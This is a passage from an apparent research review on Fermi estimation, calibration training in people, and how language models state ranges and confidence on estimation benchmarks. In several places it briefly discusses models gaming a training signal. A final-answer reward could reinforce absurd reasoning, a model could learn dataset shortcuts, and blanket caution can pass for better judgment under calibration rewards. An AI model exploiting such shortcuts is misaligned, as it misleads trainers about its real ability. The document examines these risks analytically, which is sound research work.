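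One trainee considered several numbers of people under the porch, depending on how closely they stood, and then chose one, assuming that people sheltering from rain would not squeeze together. The trainee could have given these numbers as a range. Gallart and colleagues recorded the assumption as realistic but did not judge whether any of the trainees' estimates were accurate. The experiment took an hour and included no test of what the trainees carried over to other work.

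### Confidence in the classroom

None of these researchers report asking students how sure they were or checking how often a stated range contained the true value. Researchers who train people to state probabilities do measure this, but they work in a separate field.

Albarracín and Gorgorió (2015), a study covered by the 2019 review, found that secondary students who solved Fermi problems came to trust their own calculations more than figures in newspapers. This could be healthy scepticism or overconfidence, and telling which would require comparing both sets of figures with the true values.

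Morgan (2017) studied college students who worked on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of planets where life begins. The students became more optimistic about extraterrestrial life. Several of the factors are unknown, so part of the shift may have come from multiplying guesses. The students were also taking an astrobiology course and may have learned relevant evidence there. Because the exercise has no answer key, nobody can check whether the shift made their beliefs more accurate.

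### What students get that a reward leaves out

Students working on a Fermi problem get questions about particular assumptions and can often test them, while a model in reinforcement learning gets only a score for its reply.

*From Procedures to Possibilities* (Chirinda, 2025) follows one grade 9 teacher in a South African township school who set a Fermi problem every week for six weeks. In the third week, one group gave a wrong estimate of the number of bricks in a wall, and another group challenged it by reasoning about layers and rows. In the fourth, a student wanted to estimate how many plastic bottles were sold at the school by starting with one class and multiplying. The teacher asked how the student could check that assumption first. A classmate suggested counting the six bins near the tuck shop, with about ten bottles in each, and the teacher asked what would happen if some bins were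 emptied more often than others. Such questions train students to find the weakest input, which is much of what they need to give an honest range. But Chirinda studied the teacher's development, had no comparison class and does not claim measured gains for the students.

Students can also replace a guess with a measurement. In their 2024 article, Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín list experiments, published data and surveys alongside guessing as ways to get the numbers. They describe a class in Sweden that first estimated what proportion of young people walk at least 10,000 steps a day, then tested its hypotheses with pedometers, so students could check their estimates against measurements. Other teachers use spreadsheets in which students change one guess at a time to see which guesses affect the total most. This exercise doesn't show how uncertain each guess is.

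Comparing methods is another way to check an estimate. If counting people per square metre and counting rows give answers that differ by a factor of three, at least one is badly off, and a narrow range around either would be hard to defend. *Pre-service teachers' flexibility and performance in solving Fermi problems* (2023), an analysis of errors by 224 trainees, found that those who switched methods between problems tended to perform better. This is a correlation, which may arise because stronger trainees know more methods.

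A trainer could try to build some of this into a model's reward, for example by scoring each assumption or having a second model challenge it.

### When splitting a quantity helps

Fermi's method also assumes that guessing the parts gives a better answer than guessing the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this with 280 people recruited through a university newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate either whole quantities or parts that the researchers had chosen. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate missed the truth, so 1 means an exact answer and 10 means ten times too high or too low.

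Splitting a problem into parts helped most with large, unfamiliar numbers. For the number of car accidents in the US each year, the average error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9, and for the area of the US it fell from 34 to 1.7. Across six such quantities, the median improvement was about fourfold when one error factor is divided by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement because they subtract the factors instead. Splitting made one of the six estimates worse, and for two others the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

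Splitting the question into parts made the estimates worse for three of four smaller quantities. The average error rose most for the number of Argentine immigrants to the US each year, from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. One of the parts was the US population, which the typical participant misjudged by a factor of about 2. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors were not independent.

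MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts works when the total is hard to guess, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. According to the abstract of *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, multiplying parts, as in the piano tuner example, is especially sensitive to correlated errors. A language model that chooses its own parts may not meet these conditions.

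Unlike the classroom researchers, MacGregor and Armstrong also recorded confidence. After each estimate, participants gave the probability that it was within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time, but were that close only 10.9% of the time. For those who estimated the parts, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Splitting the question into parts reduced overconfidence from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, but only by lowering confidence, since the share of close answers fell slightly.

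Taken alone, those averages look like blanket caution. The results for the six questions with separate confidence figures are more interesting.

| Quantity | Error factor, direct | Error factor, split | Confidence, direct | Confidence, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 64% | 35% |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 55% | 56% |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 | 32% | 25% |
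| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 | 28% | 19% |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 | 24% | 17% |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 | 19% | 20% |

Confidence held steady on the two questions where splitting reduced the error, the coin and the wheat harvest, and fell on the four where splitting increased it. Each group was also least confident about the question it got most wrong. People who worked through the parts may have noticed where they knew little, and the hopeful view of estimation training depends on their doing so.

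This is only slight evidence for that view. Confidence held steady on two of the six questions, and two questions picked at random would be the same two about one time in 15. The drop in confidence on the US presidents question is far out of proportion to the change in error. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that confidence fell because splitting the questions took more mental work. Their participants received the parts ready-made and were not trained, so the experiment shows the effect of using the method once but doesn't show what practice would teach.

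People can also split a probability judgment into parts. To judge how likely an event is, a person can estimate the chance of a related event, then the chance of the first event if the related one happens and if it doesn't. If the related event has a 60% chance, and the first has a 70% chance with it and 40% without it, the answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 58%. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by splitting. Their split judgments were more consistent than their direct ones when they repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate under a quadratic score, a family that includes the Brier score.

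## Whether calibration training transfers in people

The classroom researchers did not ask students how sure they were, but psychologists have trained people to state their confidence since at least the 1950s. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions, state their confidence in each answer, and then see how often they were right at each confidence level. This training resembles a calibration reward more than a Fermi lesson, because the trainer scores the stated confidence.

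### Most of the learning follows the first feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave participants 11 sessions of 200 two-choice questions. After each session, participants received a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed the results with an experimenter for 5 to 10 minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training transferred modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others.

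Such fast learning looks more like adjusting the confidence people report than acquiring a skill. Someone who discovers that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can say 75% from then on, without getting any better at telling which answers are shaky. That correction works only while new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

A follow-up by the same pair, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this. They retested 15 of their 24 trainees between three months and a year after training, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. For comparison, they tested 12 untrained people and eight specialists in probability judgment, including themselves. The trainees were the best calibrated, with an average squared gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group and 0.0100 for the specialists.

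The trainees' result is not good evidence of a lasting benefit, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half. Across all participants, 81% of answers to the easy questions were right, against 58% for the hard ones. Ideally, average confidence would differ by the same amount. The trainees' confidence differed by only 30% of that amount, or roughly 7 points, and the untrained group's by 37%. The trainees may have been "just lucky", as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put it, because the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

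The specialists adjusted their confidence to difficulty better, by 60% of the ideal amount, but all eight were underconfident. They knew from the research that people tend to be overconfident, and they seem to have overcorrected.

### Feedback on one's record against teaching about the subject

Stone and Opel (2000) compared two kinds of training in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 84 students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks and named two periods for each. The students gave the probability that each work came from the later period. After a 45-minute break for training, they did the same with 100 new slides.

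During the break, one group received performance feedback on the accuracy of their judgments. Each student saw a personal calibration graph and got a few minutes of advice, especially on avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a lecture on how to recognise the periods, and a control group did an unrelated task. The results below are for the harder half of the slides. Discrimination measures how well the stated probabilities separated earlier works from later ones, and higher is better.

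| Training | Correct | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination index | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56% → 58% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence and the lecture improved discrimination, but neither did both. On the easier slides, the lecture made overconfidence worse, because average confidence rose by about 14 points while accuracy rose by 7. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture described each period's features in such definite terms that students expected to get almost everything right.

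A student who answered 50% for every slide would have had a Brier score of 0.25. On the hard slides, the feedback group still scored worse than that after training, and only the group that heard the lecture scored better. The feedback group became less overconfident mainly by adopting something close to blanket caution, avoiding 0% and 100% and giving most answers between 30% and 70%, much as the experimenter had advised.

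### From general knowledge to other subjects

Stone and Opel trained and tested their students on the same subject. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, looked at what happens when the subject changes. They first gave 117 students questions about general knowledge and about an event the students had witnessed. Students who were more overconfident about facts also tended to be more overconfident about their memories, with a correlation of 0.34, but accuracy on the two sets was almost unrelated. A person's level of confidence therefore seems to be partly a general trait, so training on one subject could affect confidence on another.

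In a second experiment, 96 students watched a short film clip and answered general knowledge questions. Two days later they answered 50 questions about the clip. Before these questions, some students read that they had been overconfident in their general knowledge answers, some read that most people are overconfident, and the rest read neither.

The messages reduced average confidence about the clip from 69% to 56%, and overconfidence from 17 points to 6, so the effect carried over from facts to eyewitness memory. But Bornstein and Zickafoose found no improvement in discrimination, or in calibration measured at each confidence level.

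The general message also worked almost as well as the personal one, which left marginally less overconfidence. Average confidence was 58% among students who read about people in general and 54% among those who read about themselves. A statement about most people contains no information about which of a student's own memories are reliable, so the students could use it only as a reason to be less sure of everything.

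In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested people on quantities, which are closer to estimation questions. They asked 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Participants estimated, for example, how many countries the Nile crosses (general knowledge) and how many times stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal (their own field).

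After a first general knowledge test, 25 participants received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and suggested ways to improve, such as giving wider ranges. The share of their ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to about 60% on a new general knowledge test. On the petroleum questions, the share was about 50%, no better than for the 29 participants who received no feedback. Babadimas and colleagues note that 50% is still above the trained group's initial 42%, and conclude that some transfer may have occurred.

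The comparison with the untrained group is the more reliable one, but the groups were small, and the researchers moved two participants into the untrained group because they had failed a quiz on the feedback. Thirty-one participants had already taken a course that taught calibration, yet they were no better calibrated at the start than the others, which suggests that any benefit from the course had not lasted.

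Babadimas and colleagues suggest that participants did not realise the lesson applied to their own field, even though the format was identical. They propose telling people to apply it, which would be a useful experiment. An interval score would be a better measure than the share of ranges that contain the true answer, because that share could rise if people just gave wider ranges.

### Intelligence analysts with opposite errors

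Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course. Each test had two tasks. In one, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In the other, they answered 20 questions by giving a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Before the course, they made opposite errors on the two tasks. The course used the same two formats but covered general knowledge.

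During the three-to-four-hour course, trainees answer 100 questions in each format over six tests, and see the correct answers and their own calibration after each test. They also learn the "equivalent bet", in which a trainee who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between $1,000 if the answer is right and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Preferring the wheel means 80% was too high, and preferring to bet on the answer means it was too low. Trainees also practise a "premortem", in which they assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

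The analysts started out overconfident in their ranges and underconfident in their true-or-false answers. After the course, their ranges were much better calibrated, but their true-or-false answers were even more underconfident. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because overconfidence on one task cancels out underconfidence on the other. The reported averages imply that their 90% ranges still contained the true population at most about three-quarters of the time.

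If the course had taught analysts to monitor their own knowledge better, both errors should have shrunk. An analyst who is right 80% of the time but states 70% confidence should learn to state higher confidence, just as one whose ranges are too narrow should learn to widen them. Instead, confidence fell on both tasks. Accuracy on the true-or-false statements also fell, from 80% to 76%, but underconfidence still grew, so confidence must have dropped by more than 4 points. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true-or-false statements.

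Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The correlation was −0.06 for the size of the calibration error and −0.10 for the signed error, which counts overconfidence as positive and underconfidence as negative. They take this as further evidence against better self-monitoring, since a general skill should help the same people on both tasks.

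This is weaker evidence than the opposite movements. With only 20 questions per task, luck typically shifts an analyst's accuracy by about 9 points, and this noise would hide a moderate correlation. The near-zero correlation for signed error is also some evidence against the simplest version of blanket caution, in which each analyst lowers confidence by a personal amount on everything. If that had happened, the analysts who lowered their confidence most on one task should have lowered it most on the other. The analysts may instead have learned a separate downward correction for each format.

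The course itself may explain why trainees became less confident. Although the equivalent bet can in principle raise confidence as easily as lower it, the course tells trainees that most people are overconfident and instructs them to start with extremely wide ranges. It also has them look for reasons why they are wrong, with no matching exercise on why they might be right. Kelly and Mandel suggest that a course that paid equal attention to underconfidence might do better. Their results therefore don't show that self-monitoring can't be taught.

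The experiment had no untrained comparison group, and half of the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course. A longer delay would probably have weakened the gains on ranges. The failure on true-or-false statements is more striking because the analysts had just practised that exact format 100 times.

### Evidence from forecasting

The results from forecasting are more encouraging. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of a general training app reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the improvement transferred to a new subject, and the forecasts covered a much longer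 period than the analysts' test. But the effect was small and came from an analysis that matched similar students. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Stronger evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive either less than an hour of training or none. In tournaments lasting about eight to eleven months, the volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The trained group had better Brier scores in every tournament, by 10% to 12% in the first two years and 6% to 7% in the last two.

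Chang and colleagues also report that the training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it did more than lower forecasters' confidence across the board. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined the same project in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* and found that trained forecasters were less overconfident.

But the forecasters learned much more than how to state their confidence. The training covered how to start from the frequency of similar past events, average independent evidence, use statistical models and update a forecast when news arrives. In later years it also included lessons on political institutions and leaders. In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on similar past events had the best scores. This is only a correlation, and such forecasts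 may have been easier to make well. Still, it fits Stone and Opel's finding that people become better at discriminating when they learn something useful about the question.

Some of the gain may also have come from effort. Each score was an average over all the days a question was open, so forecasters could improve their scores by revising their answers as news came in. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained ones 1.35, and this difference accounted for a small part of the training effect. Unlike training, taking part in an earlier tournament did not significantly improve scores, even though forecasters could see their scores and rankings.

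Selection limits how far these results apply. In the last two tournaments, about 83% of the participants were men and 67% reported some graduate education. They chose which questions to answer, and the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 or fewer in a year. Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily after people drop out. The results therefore apply most directly to educated, persistent volunteers, who may be unusually willing to use what they learn.

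The benefit of training was still visible at the end of each tournament year, which addresses the objection about short follow-up. The tournaments are weaker evidence of distant transfer, because the training was meant for geopolitical forecasting and Chang and colleagues tested it on that same task. They did not test whether trained forecasters gave better ranges for unfamiliar quantities or were more open about gaps in their knowledge in ordinary conversation.

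### From people to models

The clearest warning for model training is that blanket caution can easily be mistaken for better judgment, as it can in some models trained with calibration rewards. Kelly and Mandel's design would also detect this in a model. The trainer would include some tasks on which the model starts out underconfident, then check whether its confidence on them rises after training. Discrimination, meaning whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, would need a separate check.

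The failures of human training are weaker evidence about what models can learn. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longest course involved 2,200 judgments, and people seem to have learned one simple correction from it. Reinforcement learning can train a model on many more scored replies, and it changes how the model produces answers as well as how confident it is in them. It might therefore improve discrimination where a graph and some advice did not. The short messages in Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiment are more like an instruction in a model's prompt than like training.

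Human training also depended on true answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not tell their trainees the correct answer to any question, but they needed an answer key to draw the calibration graphs. Kelly and Mandel note that meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are unusually well calibrated and get prompt feedback on their judgments. None of these experiments trained people on questions like the piano tuner problem, for which the trainer has no answer.

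*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why feedback on outcomes matters. People who learn the outcome of each event before judging the next should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, people judging a set of similar events should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads either 60% or 80% of the time and considers both equally likely. The honest probability of heads on each unseen toss is 70%. But over many tosses the share of heads will be close to 60% or 80%, so the person can be sure in advance that the 70% forecasts will be miscalibrated. Someone who watches the tosses can avoid this by moving their forecasts towards the true rate.

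A person's errors on different estimation questions often have the same cause. Someone who overestimates how often people maintain their possessions will overestimate the number of piano tuners, boiler engineers and bicycle mechanics alike. Each range might honestly reflect what that person knows, yet most of the ranges could be too high. Neither a person nor a model could discover this through more practice without true answers.

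## How language models handle estimation questions

Language models have become much better at estimating quantities since 2021. The ranges they give are still usually too narrow, although in one recent test they were too wide on questions nobody can answer.

### Fermi problems since 2021

In one of the oldest experiments, and the closest in the literature to estimation training, Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from 2020, on 185 real Fermi problems, on 8,000 problems built from templates such as "How many basketballs fit in a school bus?", or on both. T5 learned to answer directly and to write a short program that stated some facts, split the question into parts and calculated a result. An exact answer scored 1, and other answers lost a third of a point for each factor of ten they were off by, down to a minimum of 0.

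When T5 saw only the question, its direct answers to real problems scored 0.21 at best, slightly below the 0.22 scored by answering 1,000 to every question. The programs, which split each question into parts and used facts T5 made up, scored no more than 0.04, even though about 80% of them ran without errors. When the researchers supplied the necessary facts, the programs scored 0.36 and direct answers scored 0.18.

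Many of the made-up facts were absurd. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. This scored 0.98 because the reference answer was 85,090. To estimate how many cigarettes people have ever smoked, it multiplied 10 cigarettes a year by 10 years. Fine-tuning had taught T5 to imitate the structure of a Fermi solution without filling it with sensible facts, and a reward based only on the final figure would have reinforced the nonsensical Europe calculation. However, T5 was a weak model with few real examples, and Kalyan and colleagues did not measure its confidence or its behaviour on other tasks.

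Much newer models can have the same trouble when they break an estimate into parts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič had open models list the factors of a Fermi problem and left the multiplication to a calculator. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Even with correct arithmetic, several wrong factors can multiply into a worse answer than a single wrong guess.

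Researchers have trained models on Fermi problems since 2021, but apparently not to study honesty. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such projects from 2023, one by Yoran and colleagues and one by Rahgouy and colleagues. It describes both as tests of how well models answer hard questions.

Without any such training, later models score far higher than T5 did. Liu and colleagues measured scores of 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.44 to 0.47 for Llama 3 70B and 0.47 to 0.50 for GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the prompt. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports an average of 0.606 and a median of 0.737 for an unnamed frontier model in May 2026. A score of 0.737 means the estimate was off by a factor of about 6. This model scored about the same however many steps a problem had, but it averaged only 0.391 on quantities smaller than 1. Its real performance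 is probably somewhat better, because the answer key contains errors, including a physics problem solved with the wrong formula.

### Ranges that barely widen

These scores measure only the estimate itself. FermiEval, the test set in *LLMs are Overconfident*, also measures uncertainty, using the ranges models give for 500 problems from Science Olympiad competitions. The main models were small commercial ones: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. On average, ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

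Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty barely changed how often its ranges contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%. With 500 questions, chance typically shifts each figure by about 2 points. If the model's belief about the answer's power of ten followed a bell curve, its 99% ranges should have spanned 57% more powers of ten than its 90% ranges.

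Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, who built FermiEval, call their explanation a "perception tunnel". They assume that the model has a sensible probability distribution over possible answers, but that each reply is based on only one slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, a range meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α contains it with probability β(1 − α). With β = 0.65, ranges meant to contain the truth 90%, 95% and 99% of the time should contain it about 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results. This match is only modest support for the explanation, because coverage would also stay nearly constant if the ranges stayed about the same width for any other reason.

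If the theory is right, the slice falls in a different place each time, so a user could recover the missing tails by asking the same question many times. The 90% range would run from the 5th percentile of all the lower ends to the 95th percentile of all the upper ends.

The researchers tried two other fixes. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave a single power of ten, and the researchers built a range from the probabilities it assigned to each possible number. These ranges contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three confidence levels, so the model's output probabilities reflected more doubt than the ranges it wrote. The wider ranges worsened the interval score at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3, but improved it at the 99% level, from 238 to 191.

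Conformal prediction, the more effective repair, uses a separate set of questions with known answers. The researchers measured how far a model's ranges missed on those questions, then extended all its ranges by the same number of powers of ten. Coverage came close to the stated level for every model, and at 99% the interval score, a proper score where lower is better, fell by more than half. Blanket caution can therefore greatly improve a proper score without changing the model, so a training method meant to teach honest uncertainty should have to beat this correction.

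### Checkable questions that are hard to look up

Old competition problems have only approximate answer keys, and a model may have seen them before. The OPENESTIMATE benchmark from Renda and colleagues avoids much of this by randomly filtering three datasets: a US health survey, pay figures from the job site Glassdoor and company funding records from PitchBook. A program applies up to three conditions and averages the matching rows, which gives, for example, the mean funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than 10 employees. It skips groups that are too small and groups whose average is within 5% of the figure for the whole dataset, or so close that chance could explain the difference. Of the 178 questions, 19 are about averages for a whole dataset, which a model is more likely to have seen.

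With this recipe, a trainer could easily produce large numbers of estimation questions, know how precise each answer is, and score a model's whole stated distribution. Renda and colleagues leave training to future work. A model trained this way could take two shortcuts. Because the 5% rule selects only groups that differ from the average, the model could learn to push its estimates away from the average, even though many real groups are close to it. It could also just learn more about American weights or salaries. Testing it on a dataset not used in training would help distinguish that knowledge from better judgment of its own uncertainty.

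Renda and colleagues compared models' estimates with the average of a few randomly chosen rows, such as five patients or five job postings. Overall, the estimates were about as good as the average of five rows, but this varied by subject. The table shows how often o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, came closer to the truth than the sample average. It also shows the ratio of the model's CRPS to that of five rows, where a ratio above 1 means the model did worse.

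| Subject | Beat 5 rows | Beat 30 rows | CRPS ratio, against 5 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% | 1.17 |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 1.01 |
| Pay and jobs | 37% | 9% | 2.42 |

The estimates were more useful when combined with data. Updating o4-mini's estimate with five rows of data beat using those five rows alone about 70% of the time in each subject.

On health questions, models tended to state more uncertainty where their errors were larger. This link was unreliable on questions about pay and funding, and it depended more on the subject than on the model. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls how varied a model's replies are) or the amount of reasoning had little effect.

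A larger test with newer models found the same overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions using a similar method. Ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. More reasoning produced wider ranges, but they didn't contain the truth significantly more often. In a small trial, access to web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate.

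Part of the problem is that the questions can be ambiguous. One asks what percentage of people in Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", but only the dataset defines the cutoff for "extremely high". An honest range would have to cover that ambiguity too, or the model could ask what the phrase means. Most of the replies that Hobor and colleagues recorded as invalid were requests for clarification or more information, which they consider an appropriate response when a model is unsure.

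Other errors were consistently in one direction. On questions about the share of Americans with some health characteristic, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A trainer with an answer key could correct this kind of shared error.

### What newer models do on other tasks

Models do better on forecasting questions. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search news articles published up to August 2025. The table compares some of the results with those from the other tests.

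| Questions | Model | Coverage asked for | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| Fermi problems | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| Statistics from datasets | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Statistics from datasets | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20.0% |
| Statistics from datasets | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% |
| Forecasts with news search | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% |
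| Forecasts with news search | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% |
| Forecasts with news search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but the type of question matters at least as much. On the forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 65% to 73% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did, although the prompt asked for less certainty than Hobor and colleagues did. Unlike a question about a random subgroup, a news article often supplies a recent figure to start from. Coverage was also lower for larger quantities, with most models above 80% for quantities between 1 and 10 and most below 65% for those above 100,000.

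Qin and Andriushchenko also found that every model gave wider ranges where its estimates were further off, which would suggest discrimination. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true value. When the truth is much smaller than the estimate, both ratios become large, so some of this pattern would appear even if the models could not distinguish weak estimates from strong ones.

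Wider ranges don't help if they are in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well algorithms would perform. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals. Even so, GPT-5's ranges contained the true value only 15.4% of the time and Gemini 3's 13.0%, compared with 36.5% for random ranges.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's estimates of its own ability. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. For the 87 that were valid and still open, its stated chances averaged 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35. Stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored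 0.09.

The model's choice of problems exaggerates this gap, because picking the conjectures that look most solvable favours those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The same would happen to a person. The model's estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures than as probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 conjectures with stated chances of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. With only nine successes, the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.1, so the model may rank problems well or hardly better than chance.

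Language models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes unknowable questions, on which high-performing models tended to state 25% confidence, which means "I don't know" in that test. They guessed right far more often than that. Training that lowers confidence on everything would make this underconfidence worse, much as the calibration course did for the intelligence analysts' true-or-false answers.

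Training may have caused part of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a model of general text into an assistant. On multiple-choice exam questions, instruction tuning and the chat format together raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 16 points. The ECE of Qwen3 (4B) rose from 0.04 to 0.24, even though its accuracy improved.

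The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's removed some of the excess confidence without any training. The questions had four options and known answers, so the result may not extend to estimating ranges for unknown quantities. Still, it suggests that ordinary training can raise confidence, and that other training might therefore lower it.

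### When a model agrees with itself

A user without an answer key might ask a model the same question many times and trust the result if the answers agree. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this approach by collecting 2.51 million answers to 529 of Kalyan and colleagues' problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question about 350 times. They did not test frontier models, and they switched off extended reasoning. A single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions, depending on the model.

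They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three pieces:

error = overall bias + shared error on this question + scatter of this one answer.

Averaging N answers to a question reduces only the scatter between them, not the bias or the errors they share. If the shared errors have variance A and the scatter has variance B, the expected squared error of the average is bias² + A + B/N. The fraction A/(A + B) is the share of the variation in errors that comes from the question rather than the individual reply. Its median across the models was 0.906. By this measure, thirty answers are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, because 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1. In practice, combining thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

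Suppose a model answers the piano tuner question thirty times, always with a figure between 250 and 350, and a reliable count gives 60. The average answer, about 300, is five times that count, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the answers alone. With a shared fraction of 0.906, the full spread of a model's errors is about three times the spread of its answers to one question. If the errors followed bell curves, a 90% range based only on the spread of those answers would contain the true value about 40% of the time.

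All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This tendency accounts for a median of only 17% of the shared variance in their errors. Wrong answers in the answer key don't explain most of the rest either, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the average errors only slightly.

When copies of a model discussed a question, their answers converged but became barely more accurate. In teams of five, the typical spread between answers fell by 93% over three rounds, from a factor of about 1.6 to 1.03. For 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five copies gave the same final number on at least half the questions. The variance of the shared error changed by less than 1%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies revise their answers alone. Those answers drifted further apart, yet accuracy improved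 at least as much as after discussion. A software fault had shown some copies misread versions of their teammates' numbers, but excluding the affected teams did not change the result.

Raising the sampling temperature in four models quadrupled the spread of their answers but changed the error by about 1% at most. Mixing five different models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but the mixture was not reliably better than a team of copies of its best member. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

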